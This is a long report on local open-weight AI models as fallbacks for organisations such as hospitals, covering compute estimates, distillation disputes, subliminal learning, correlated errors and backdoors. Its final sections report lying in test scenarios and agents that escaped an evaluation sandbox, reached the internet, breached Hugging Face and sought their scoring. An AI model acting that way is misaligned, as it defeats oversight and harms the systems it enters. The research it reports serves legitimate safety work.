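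If the model needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning per letter, each letter takes 21 seconds. The 500 waiting letters then take almost three hours, and the hospital exceeds its time limit. It could process several letters at once or use more workstations. Using several small machines also makes a failure less disruptive. If one of four fails, the hospital loses a quarter of its capacity rather than all of it, as it would with a single large server.

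A large model is worth its scarce and expensive hardware when the smaller one fails the organisation's own tests. That is more likely for software maintenance and cyber defence, which consist of long agent tasks, than for ranking letters or turning a transcript into a note. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b, the best local model they tested, handled 71% of single questions adequately. Choosing the best local model for each question raised this to 89%, but they chose after seeing the answers. A hospital cannot do that with a new letter, but it can test models on each function in advance and use the smallest one that passes.

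## Estimating how much work local hardware could carry

A hospital with two servers of its own may be well prepared, but its plan does not show whether there is enough hardware for all the hospitals, banks and public agencies that might lose the same AI models at the same time.

Discussions of this problem tend to mix up four quantities.

| Quantity | Best figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inference that runs on phones, laptops and workstations | Probably small | No reliable measurement |
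| Share of inference that uses open-weight models, on any hardware | More than half on one routing service; at most about 12% in production at American enterprises | Each figure covers a different group of users |
| Share of questions that a local model could answer acceptably | 71% for the best single model | Single questions and models from 2025 |
| Share of AI computing power outside the five largest American data-centre owners | 29% at the end of 2025 | Most of it already has work to do |

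How much a person uses open-weight models can differ widely from how much they run on local hardware. A programmer who sends every request to Kimi K3.1 Pro through a web service uses only an open-weight model but runs nothing locally.

### Inference on phones and computers

Models that run offline send no usage data, so any percentage given for on-device inference is hard to trust. In *Agents at the Edge*, Mainelli and Ma (2026) of the market-research firm IDC conclude that the first wave of AI-capable devices "didn't shift much inference from the cloud". They blame operating-system companies that promised too much, software companies that ignored the new chips, savings that never appeared, and cloud models that stayed far better. The rest of their presentation is optimistic about devices, which makes this admission more credible.

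Sales of capable computers are a poor measure of how much AI work local hardware could carry. The research firm Canalys expected manufacturers to ship more than 100 million "AI PCs" in 2025, about 40% of all PCs, according to an unsigned report, *AI Edge & Consumer Electronics*. The report attributes those sales mostly to companies replacing old Windows 10 machines, and many buyers may never run a language model on them.

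### How much work open-weight models do

The largest public record of model use comes from OpenRouter, the routing service whose traffic showed GLM-5.2's rise in June. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens from the service, which then had over five million developers and offered more than 300 models. *One year of OpenRouter* (Codesota, 2026) follows the nine largest vendors until April 2026. In twelve months, the share of tokens from Chinese developers of open-weight models rose from almost nothing to more than half.

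This overstates their share of AI use in general. People choose a routing service to compare models and prices, while a bank with an OpenAI or Anthropic contract usually connects directly. Token counts also favour cheap models. As Codesota points out, tokens from premium vendors cost 10 to 30 times as much, so the same customers may spend most of their money on proprietary models. Some of the Chinese companies also sell closed models. On the other hand, OpenRouter's data exclude models that people run on their own hardware.

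Surveys of businesses suggest much lower use of open-weight models. If three proprietary providers handle 88% of production use among American enterprises, as Menlo Ventures estimated, open-weight models can have at most about 12%. But Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, and American enterprises are more cautious about Chinese models than most users. Proprietary companies also appear to earn most of the revenue. Mreža's *Tko ima najveće prihode među svim LLM-ovima?* reports Counterpoint Research's estimate that language models earned $20.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with about 80% going to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. However, revenue understates open-weight use, because a hospital that runs a downloaded model pays the model's developer nothing.

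Use of open-weight models is growing. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, Mozilla found that use of the most popular ones rose by more than 90% in June 2026, the month of both the Fable suspension and the release of GLM-5.2. None of these sources supports a single worldwide percentage, and even a high one would be little evidence of local capacity, since OpenRouter's traffic runs in data centres.

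### How many questions a small model can answer

The *Intelligence per Watt* study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues is the most thorough attempt to estimate how much work could move to local machines. They tested more than 20 models from four families (Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0) on eight kinds of accelerator. The test questions included half a million real prompts sent to ChatGPT, another half a million reasoning problems, mostly in science and mathematics, and about 38,500 questions from two hard multiple-choice tests.

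The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, did much better on the chat prompts (89%) than on the reasoning problems (65%). The reasoning problems and the tests had reference answers. For chat, an AI judge compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model from 2025, and a tie counted as a success. An "acceptable" chat reply therefore only had to match that model's, which might not satisfy a demanding user.

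Success on medical questions depended heavily on the type of question. On those the researchers classified under doctors and other health professionals, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 89% of chat prompts, 79% of questions in the easier test and 48% in the graduate-level one. Such questions made up only 1.8% of the chat prompts, whereas arts, design and media made up 47%. A hospital's letters would look quite different from this sample, which also left out very long prompts and chats in other languages.

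The study's title refers to accuracy per watt, the share of successful answers divided by the accelerator's average power draw. This ratio rose 5.3-fold in two years.

| Year | Best local model | Hardware | Success | Power (calculated) | Accuracy per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 293 W | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 271 W | 0.00180 |
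| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 171 W | 0.00418 |

Better models raised the success rate from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1. Hardware accounts for the other factor of 1.7, as power fell from about 293 to 171 watts. The measure ignores time, so the 5.3-fold gain does not mean that a computer can now answer 5.3 times as many questions a day. With the same 4-billion-parameter model, an iPhone 16 Pro achieved about seven times the accuracy per watt of an M4 Max, but it took 37 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 seconds for the M4 Max.

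Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a day with 80 million questions in which four small models on M4 Max machines shared the work with a large model in a data centre. The small models could handle 81% of the questions. If a program sent each question to a suitable model 80% of the time, the system used 64% less energy than the large model alone. An organisation short of large servers could divide its work in the same way. However, the simulation assumes that someone notices every wrongly assigned question and passes it to the large model. In practice, a hospital would sometimes get a bad answer from a small model and not know it.

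The models in the study date from October 2025 or earlier, so today's small models would probably do better on the same questions.

### Why agent tasks are harder to move

A person can read a chatbot's bad answer and reject it, but an agent acts on its bad decisions, and its later steps start from the results. An agent also has to call its tools in exactly the right format, and its growing context strains a small machine's memory.

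The same study included a small test of agents. On an M4 Max, gpt-oss-120b completed 28% of 80 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, where an agent works through a computer's command line. The best model on that machine, MiniMax-M2.5, completed 37.5%, but only 14% of 165 tasks in GAIA, a test of general assistants that use tools. On eight H100s in a data centre, MiniMax-M2.5 scored two percentage points higher on each test and ran about eleven times faster. Accuracy was therefore limited mainly by the model rather than the Mac, although the Mac's slower speed would matter for urgent work.

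*Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (autumn 2026) similarly concludes that small models are not yet suitable for general agent tasks on their own. It reviews attempts to let them run whole agent tasks and finds that the models succeed only with a lot of help, such as a short fixed list of tools or special training examples.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a narrow job. When a local agent started from an existing simulation, it passed 73% of the runs that required repairing a defect and 75% of those that required developing the design further. It solved few tasks that started from a written specification. Cloud models passed 84% to 100% of runs on most kinds of task in one of the two test sets. The local agent's strengths suit a fallback fairly well, because during an emergency a software team mostly needs to repair existing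 systems and can postpone building new ones.

Another approach is to run most of a task on a small local model and call a strong model only for a few critical steps. *EdgeWise* (2026) does this for programming tasks with a cloud model, greatly reducing cloud model use while keeping performance competitive. If the proprietary model were gone, a hospital group could send the critical steps to one large open-weight model on a shared server. This approach does not help an organisation that cannot reach any strong model.

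### Who owns the accelerators

Epoch AI counts computing power in H100-equivalents, so an accelerator that can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running.

By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at that time, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad.

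The other 29% is an upper limit for local compute in data centres. The true figure must be much lower, because the 29% includes specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rents accelerators to OpenAI, as well as the data centres of SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and all the Chinese hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* puts a large remainder under "Other", so it doesn't show how much belongs to hospitals, banks or universities. The data cover accelerators for data centres and omit gaming cards and laptops.

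Some companies also use accelerators they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had at the end of 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Together they had 6.1 million, less than half of the world's running accelerators. Other users include smaller AI companies, services that host open-weight models, and the systems that choose advertisements and videos.

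The trend is unfavourable for local fallbacks because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies with 20% of the world's computing power quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years.

### A rough estimate

Suppose all five developers' models, and the hardware that ran them, had become unavailable in May 2026. Could other hardware have done the essential part of the models' work?

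Google processed more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month at that time, according to Spider's Web's *Google pokazał swoją potęgę. "Nigdy nie sądziłem, że powiem biliard* (2026). That is about 105 trillion a day. Google DeepMind has 26% of the five developers' computing power. If the other four process as many tokens per unit of computing power, the total is about 400 trillion a day. The true total could easily be half or twice that, because many of Google's tokens probably come from small models, and Anthropic's customers tend to use large ones.

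Nobody has measured what fraction of this is essential. Google's developer interface handled about 19 billion tokens a minute in May, roughly a quarter of the company's total. Much of the rest presumably came from Google's own products, such as the AI summaries above search results. People who lose those summaries still have the results, which suggests that the essential fraction is low. A tenth would be 40 trillion tokens a day, but anything from 1% to 30% seems possible.

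Nearly all of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 should have been running by May. The five big owners hold all but 5.8 million of them. Subtracting the Chinese companies' 1 million and SpaceXAI's 0.6 million leaves 4.2 million. Their owners already use them, and Epoch AI reports that rental prices for accelerators rose about 30% in 2026 because supply was tight. If the owners could free a tenth of them, 420,000 would be available.

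The hardest number to choose is the output of each H100-equivalent. Lambda's measurement for DeepSeek V4 Pro works out at about 250 tokens a second. Since the hardware has to cope with peaks of three times the average load, its average output over a day is only about 80 tokens a second. LMSYS's faster set-up for Kimi K3 gives about 350.

Large operators appear to do better still. If DeepMind uses half of its computing power for inference, as OpenAI did in 2025, Google processes about 1,500 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. The result for China is similar. Hale (2026) reports in *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* that the country uses more than 140 trillion tokens a day, and Chinese companies own about a million H100-equivalents. Both results are probably too high, because the token counts are several months newer than the hardware figures and Chinese companies also use hardware that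 Epoch AI does not count.

With 350 as the middle value, the available hardware produces

420,000 × 350 × 86,400 ≈ 12.7 trillion tokens a day,

which is 32% of the 40 trillion needed. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Middle value | Range | Essential work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day at the five developers | 400 trillion | 800 to 200 trillion | 16% to 64% |
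| Essential share | 10% | 30% to 1% | 11% to over 300% |
| H100-equivalents outside the main providers | 4.2 million | 3 to 5 million | 23% to 38% |
| Share that owners could free | 10% | 3% to 30% | 10% to 95% |
| Tokens a second per H100-equivalent | 350 | 80 to 1,500 | 7% to 136% |

The essential share affects the estimate most. Its range is a guess, but users can change it more than any other assumption. A hospital, for example, can reduce the hardware it needs without spending money by keeping letter triage and giving up summaries. Output per accelerator has the second-largest effect. Better inference software increases it, as does a smaller model, if that model can do the job. An extra million accelerators would make little difference by comparison.

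The 32% figure is not a forecast, because the answer could be under 1% or many times what is needed if several assumptions are wrong in the same direction. Local hardware could not have taken over everything the five developers did in May, since even with the highest output in the table it would have produced 54 trillion of the 400 trillion tokens. But a fallback for the most urgent work may be feasible, because local hardware could handle 1% or 2% of the total on the middle assumptions.

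A worldwide total also doesn't show where the hardware is. A hospital can't use a university's idle cluster in another country if it has no contract with the university, no secure connection to the cluster and no permission to send patient data there. H100-equivalents don't account for memory bandwidth, so two chips with the same rating can differ in output.

The estimate will soon be out of date because token use is growing quickly. *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration* (O'Shei, 2026) cites a figure of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for Google's interface in October, 68% more than in May.

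Personal computers could add some capacity. If 100 million AI PCs each generated 20 tokens a second for an hour a day, they would produce 7.2 trillion tokens a day. That is more than half of what the freed accelerators could produce, but few owners have a suitable model installed. If a tenth did, the total would be 0.7 trillion. Most of these machines can also hold only small models. Qwen3-4B, which would fit, answered 49% of the questions in the *Intelligence per Watt* study, so it could help a clerk sort letters but could not replace a programming agent.

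### Reusing the cloud's own data centres

A loss of trust in the proprietary models may leave the hardware sound. If users still trusted the data centres, operators could load open-weight models onto the same accelerators. If all five developers divided their computing power as OpenAI did, about 3 million H100-equivalents would become available. At 350 tokens a second each, they would produce around 90 trillion tokens a day, more than twice the 40 trillion needed for essential work, so there would no longer be a shortage.

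The idea needs no new technology, because the big clouds already host open-weight models alongside proprietary ones, as Epoch AI notes.

Contracts are the main legal obstacle to reassigning an AI company's servers. Anthropic rents most of its hardware from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. A cloud company normally cannot take servers from a paying tenant just because the public has lost confidence in the tenant's model. The tenant may also need the servers to find and repair the fault. The American government stopped Claude Fable 5 within hours in June, but its order gave nobody else a right to the machines that had been running the model.

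The licence terms for commercial hosts of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Ergo add another step. Amazon has an advantage because it can host Ergo without asking permission. Google and Meta own models as well as data centres, so they would have to decide to replace their own product with a competitor's.

Inference software that runs well on Nvidia hardware needs different low-level code for Google's own TPUs and for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and engineers who write it in a hurry may introduce faults. TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, and Anthropic uses a campus in Indiana with about 500,000 H100-equivalents of Trainium2. Ergo is again easier to adapt, since Amazon has already optimised it for the newer Trainium3.

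Operators would also have to find out whether the suspect model had ever controlled the data centre's software. If its agents had managed servers or held administrators' passwords, engineers would need to check the machines before loading anything else.

Moving the files would take the least time. A server with a 100-gigabit connection can copy Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes in about two minutes, and loading a large model takes between 15 minutes and several hours. Negotiating contracts, approving the new service for patient data and testing it on real letters could take weeks. Buying more hardware would not be quicker. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave needed about three months to put delivered equipment into service in early 2025, and still needed weeks at the end of that year.

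Cloud companies could do much of this work in advance. They could keep tested versions of two or three open-weight models for each type of chip, and write into their leases what happens to the hardware if a tenant's model has to stop. Customers could then pay to reserve part of that capacity. Governments would probably have to decide who gets priority, because otherwise the spare servers would go to the highest bidder on the day, and an advertising company can often outbid a hospital.

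## Checking whether the fallback can itself be trusted

If a hospital stops using its usual model because someone may have tampered with it, the fallback has to be free of the same fault. Running the fallback locally gives the hospital control over the machine and the files, but doesn't change how the model behaves, which depends on its training.

### What local running secures

Nobody outside the hospital can switch off a model that runs on the hospital's own server, the way Claude Fable 5 was switched off for its users. The model also stays the same until the hospital replaces it. UK AISI counts this among the benefits of open weights, along with not having to send data back to the provider.

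These protections depend on how staff set up the server. Inference software that updates itself can change the model's output overnight, and error reports sent to the software's maker can include patient data. Flaws in the weights also remain until the hospital replaces them. A provider that learns of a weakness can fix its service for every customer the same day, but the hospital has to hear about the problem, download a new version and test it.

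The download also leaves out whatever the provider has built around the model. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a test of seven models published on the forum LessWrong, included questions on six subjects that are politically sensitive in China. Moonshot's service rejected 40 of these 48 requests before they reached Kimi K3. A hospital running its own copy of K3 would not have that filter. GLM-5.2 received the questions but gave uncensored answers to only 17% of them, and most of this evasiveness is in the weights, so it comes with the download.

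### How one model learns from another

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. It is a common way to make a small model from a large one. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls distillation authorised when a company uses its own models or a licence permits it. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers. If the trainer has access to the teacher's internals, the student can also learn from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, which carry much more information.

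Google has trained small Gemma models from larger ones in this way. A hospital that normally uses Gemini and keeps a Gemma model on a workstation therefore cannot assume that the two are independent, even though nobody disputes that Google's training was legal.

The disputes of 2026 concern distillation without permission. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the exchanges involved programming, tool use and agentic work. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post describes this evidence but omits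 the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three had replied publicly by publication.

The argument intensified after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. A day earlier, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to a new architecture, according to Li (2026). Li's article, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that OpenAI's Dean Ball, a critic of K3's release, also thought distillation could not explain its performance.

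Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that his company must have trained K3 in the 15 days after Fable's release on 1 July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him alongside researchers who complained that the government had shown no evidence. Xian's point about timing is fair, but he left out the three days in June when Fable was first on sale, and the point does not apply to older Claude models, which had been available for months.

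Two more accusations followed in September. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had secretly passed nearly 300,000 Kimi users' requests to Claude, mainly to Opus, through 5,380 fake accounts, and had later trained Kimi on the answers. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, which relays a Bloomberg report, notes that China's commerce ministry had already rejected claims of industrial distillation as having no factual or legal basis. OpenAI then described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked a core group of those involved to Moonshot. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* puts the busiest days at 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot announced K3, so requests from those days cannot explain the results Moonshot published at launch.

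Outsiders can test the models but cannot check the account records. In the LessWrong test, K3 called itself Claude in four of ten runs on 17 July. In a separate study, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that K3 could also produce dated version names of Claude models, but that most of its claims to be Claude came in response to one phrasing of the question. Such answers are interpreted in the LessWrong test as a sign that K3 had absorbed text about Claude's identity, not as proof of distillation, because the public internet contains a lot of text by and about Claude. K3 also did not write like Claude. It used Claude's typical phrases about honesty roughly a tenth as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

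The Decoder argues that distillation could also explain K3's weak cyber results. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. But a model trained without Claude could have the same weakness.

K3 therefore probably learned something from Claude's text, but nobody outside the companies can say how much or by what route. This is enough reason for a hospital that wants a fallback in case Claude becomes untrustworthy to treat Kimi as possibly related to Claude. If Anthropic's claim about rerouted requests is true, some people who thought they were trying Kimi online were reading Claude's answers. A hospital should test the downloaded weights, because good results from the online service may not carry over to them.

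Hospitals can also create such a dependence themselves. The quickest way to adapt a fallback to letter triage is to fine-tune it on the thousands of rankings the usual model has already produced. That is distillation too, and it would pass the usual model's mistakes on to the fallback. Rankings that doctors have checked take longer to collect but avoid this problem.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

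A model trained on another model's output can sometimes pick up a trait that a reader would not notice in the training text. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. The researchers also passed on misaligned behaviour through numbers, after removing those with bad associations, such as 666.

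In their experiments, the effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same *base model*, the model as it was before either received its special training. Two copies of one base model represent the same idea in the same way, so training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also tends to move it towards the teacher's other preferences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation with tests on ten traits, in which the internal pattern for a trait helped predict text from the same model more reliably than text from a different one.

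Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They used small models whose training histories are public and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
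| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and the last is for pairs of Pythia and OLMo models. Transfer between different models was usually weak, but in one run with different initial weights and data order the gain reached 61 points. Tang and colleagues also found that students learned the preference more consistently, and with less training, from the teacher's probabilities than from its numbers. Distillation inside one company, where the trainer can see those probabilities, may therefore pass on hidden traits more effectively than training on secretly collected answers.

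Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, linked it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the opening instruction. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in 13% when the test used none.

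Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They agree that training all the parameters on about 26,000 number lists had almost no effect. After this full training, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for the smallest LoRA adapter. But with far more data, full training passed on the preference too. A large developer works with far more data than these experiments used, so full training alone doesn't guarantee that a preference won't be passed on.

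A model can also pass a preference to an unrelated model through ordinary text. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a teacher model with a strong preference for something, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday requests. Filters removed every answer that mentioned the subject of the preference, but student models from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the remaining answers. Later investigation found faint traces of the preference in the text, which human readers could often identify.

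For models trained separately by different developers, such as Claude and Kimi, imitation is a bigger concern than hidden signals. A student model trained on millions of a teacher's answers can copy the teacher's habits and misconceptions directly. The experiments with numbers matter more for models that share a base, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen model. An organisation that distrusts one of those versions should not use the other as its fallback.

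### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose that the hospital's usual model and its fallback each put 5% of letters in the wrong category. The chance that both get a letter wrong is

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong, given that the first is wrong).

If the errors are independent, the fallback also misplaces 5% of the letters the first model gets wrong, so both models fail on 0.25% of letters, or five of the 2,000 a day. If the fallback instead misplaces 40% of those letters, both fail on 2%, or 40 a day. The fallback's overall error rate is 5% in both cases.

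The difference matters most when the hospital uses the fallback to recheck a month's work by a suspect model. The suspect model has misplaced 3,000 of 60,000 letters. An independent fallback would overlook 150 of these, but the correlated one would overlook 1,200.

Tests suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, as well as 20 models that rated job applicants' CVs. On the leaderboards, pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two Llama models with a common ancestor did so 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the study reports no known public statement of a link between them. Agreement that high suggests a hidden relationship, and an organisation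 can use the same comparison to look for one.

An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), looked at 37 models' answers to a test of more than 12,000 questions. There were 160 questions that every model got wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, there would have been only about three, even if each model had got 80% of the test wrong. On the questions that every model missed, guessing would have led about 23% of the models to the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%.

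*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested whether a vote among models removes such errors. Models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. Checking an answer against a second and third model may therefore give the hospital more confidence than it should.

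These studies probably overstate the danger somewhat. When a question's official answer is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked as making the same mistake. Multiple-choice tests also offer tempting wrong options that a referral letter does not. The 40% above is only an illustration, because how often two models' wrong answers agree differs from how often the second model fails when the first does.

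A hospital can measure how often its fallback also misplaces the letters that its usual model misplaces. If the usual model misplaces 15 of 300 test letters and the fallback misplaces six of those 15, the estimate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 68%. Narrowing the interval to ten points either side would take around 90 mistakes by the usual model. At the same error rate, that means testing about 1,850 letters that doctors have ranked.

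*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models have more similar errors. A planner may therefore have to choose between accuracy and independence. A weaker model that misplaces 10% of letters, but only 15% of those the first model misplaced, would overlook 450 of the 3,000 errors in the recheck instead of 1,200. It would be the better checker, but as a replacement it would misplace twice as many new letters. A hospital with room for both models could use the weaker one for checking and keep the stronger one as the replacement.

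### Hidden behaviour and weak security

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a particular phrase. In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published experiments on how much bad training data it takes to create one. They mixed planted documents into the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to corrupt.

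The backdoor in these experiments only made the models produce gibberish. The study did not show that so few documents could cause more complicated behaviour, or that the result holds for models with a trillion parameters. The risk also applies to proprietary models, because they too learn from text collected from the internet. Outsiders cannot check the training data of most models, whether open-weight or proprietary.

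Ordinary testing is poor at finding backdoors. If a trigger occurs in one letter in 100,000, a test with 300 letters has a 0.3% chance of including it. Running the fallback on a month's 60,000 letters raises the chance to 45%. If the trigger is a phrase the attacker invented, it would never appear in old letters. Retraining may not remove a backdoor. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that backdoors they had built into models survived standard safety training.

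Weak security is easier to measure. In September 2025, CAISI tested how often malicious instructions in the material agents were working on could divert them from their task. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the evaluation, followed such instructions 12 times as often as those running on the American models. This weakness matters for any agent that reads referral letters and can change patient records, because the letters come from outside the organisation and could contain malicious instructions.

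CAISI later found that a model's behaviour can depend on the language of the question. When questioned in Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Chinese politics rarely comes up in hospital letters, but a clinic that receives letters in several languages should test its fallback in all of them.

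The LessWrong test found that a model's honesty can vary just as much with its instructions. It gave each model five scenarios that rewarded a lie. In one, a hiring manager asks whether the model has finished summarising a document it never received, and promises the job only to candidates who say yes. With no opening instruction, GLM-5.2 lied in 63% to 69% of runs. An instruction containing only the date reduced this to 43%, and telling the model it was an assistant, under any name, reduced it to 20–40%. Kimi K3 lied in about 1% of runs. Two older American open-weight models lied more often than GLM, Llama in 74% of runs and Gemma in 87%, so the developer's country is a poor guide to a model's honesty.

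The scenarios are fictional, and a model that lies in a short role-play may never deceive anyone when handling a real letter. Still, the result shows that a hospital should test its fallback with the exact instructions its own software will send.

### Does it help that anyone can inspect the weights?

Supporters of open weights argue that a model deserves more trust if thousands of researchers can inspect its internals than if they can only query it through a service. Some findings require access to the weights. Nief and colleagues traced a hidden preference to specific words in the prompt and parts of the network by switching the added parameters on and off. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) introduced a method that identifies such a preference from a single trained model's weights. It worked for nearly every student model they tested, including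 some whose preference did not show in the images those models helped to generate.

Findings about downloaded weights also stay valid, because anyone who keeps the same weights can repeat a test years later and get comparable results. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights when the LessWrong test was repeated on 20 July. K3 no longer called itself Claude, and without the weights, outsiders could not tell whether Moonshot had changed the model or something around it.

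Sceptics reply that nobody can read a model's weights, a file of up to trillions of numbers, the way a programmer reads source code line by line. Amjith and colleagues were looking for simple preferences that researchers had put in the weights. Current methods can find a trait of a known kind, show which parts of a network contribute to a known behaviour, and reveal that two models share an ancestor. They cannot show that a model has no backdoor, or explain what it will do in every situation. Openness also creates a security risk. UK AISI points out that the developer of a published model can no longer monitor its use or improve its safeguards.

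A hospital has nobody who could examine a trillion parameters, so open weights help it judge whether a model can be trusted only if institutes and universities have tested the exact version it runs and published what they found. That favours a widely used model that is a few months old over one released last week, even if the newer model scores higher.

### The distributor and the software

Even a sound model can be compromised before it reaches the hospital. Most organisations download open weights from Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026. OpenAI said it was running cyber-security evaluations with reduced safeguards, and that an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to reach the internet, and entered other organisations' systems.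 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation scored them.

According to that account, the agents were not trying to corrupt the models stored on the site. But an intruder who could replace files at a main distributor might reach thousands of organisations at once. Many of these organisations keep open weights because they distrust AI systems from companies like OpenAI.

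A *hash* can show whether a file has been altered. It is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. If the hash of the hospital's copy matches the one the developer published, the two files are the same. Checking the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 takes 26 minutes at one gigabyte a second. The hospital should get the published hash from a different place than the file, because an intruder who can replace the weights on a site may also be able to replace the hash next to them. Comparing hashes with another organisation that downloaded the model earlier is a good second check. A match shows only that nobody has altered the weights since publication, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor introduced during training.

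The hospital should also keep a copy on disks disconnected from the network, along with the inference software and everything needed to install it. Some models come with small programs that run when the model loads. Staff should prefer file formats that contain only numbers, and have someone read any program the model requires.

Programmers probably write open-source inference software with help from Claude, GPT and other proprietary models, as they now do much other open-source code. If a hospital came to distrust one of those models, its fallback might be running on code that the same model had helped to write. There is no public evidence that a model has deliberately planted a fault in such software, but accidental faults are common, such as the AMD setting that can silently corrupt Kimi K3's output.

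Running the same weights under two inference programs, such as vLLM and SGLang, helps find these faults. With random variation switched off, both should give the same answers apart from small rounding differences. A hospital can also keep an older version of the software from before the suspect model was in use, although that version will lack recent security fixes. Because a triage server needs no internet connection, staff can block all outgoing traffic. Even corrupted software would then have no ordinary way to send patient data out of the building.

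### What an organisation can check

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare file hashes with an independent source | Nobody has altered the weights since publication | Faults from training |
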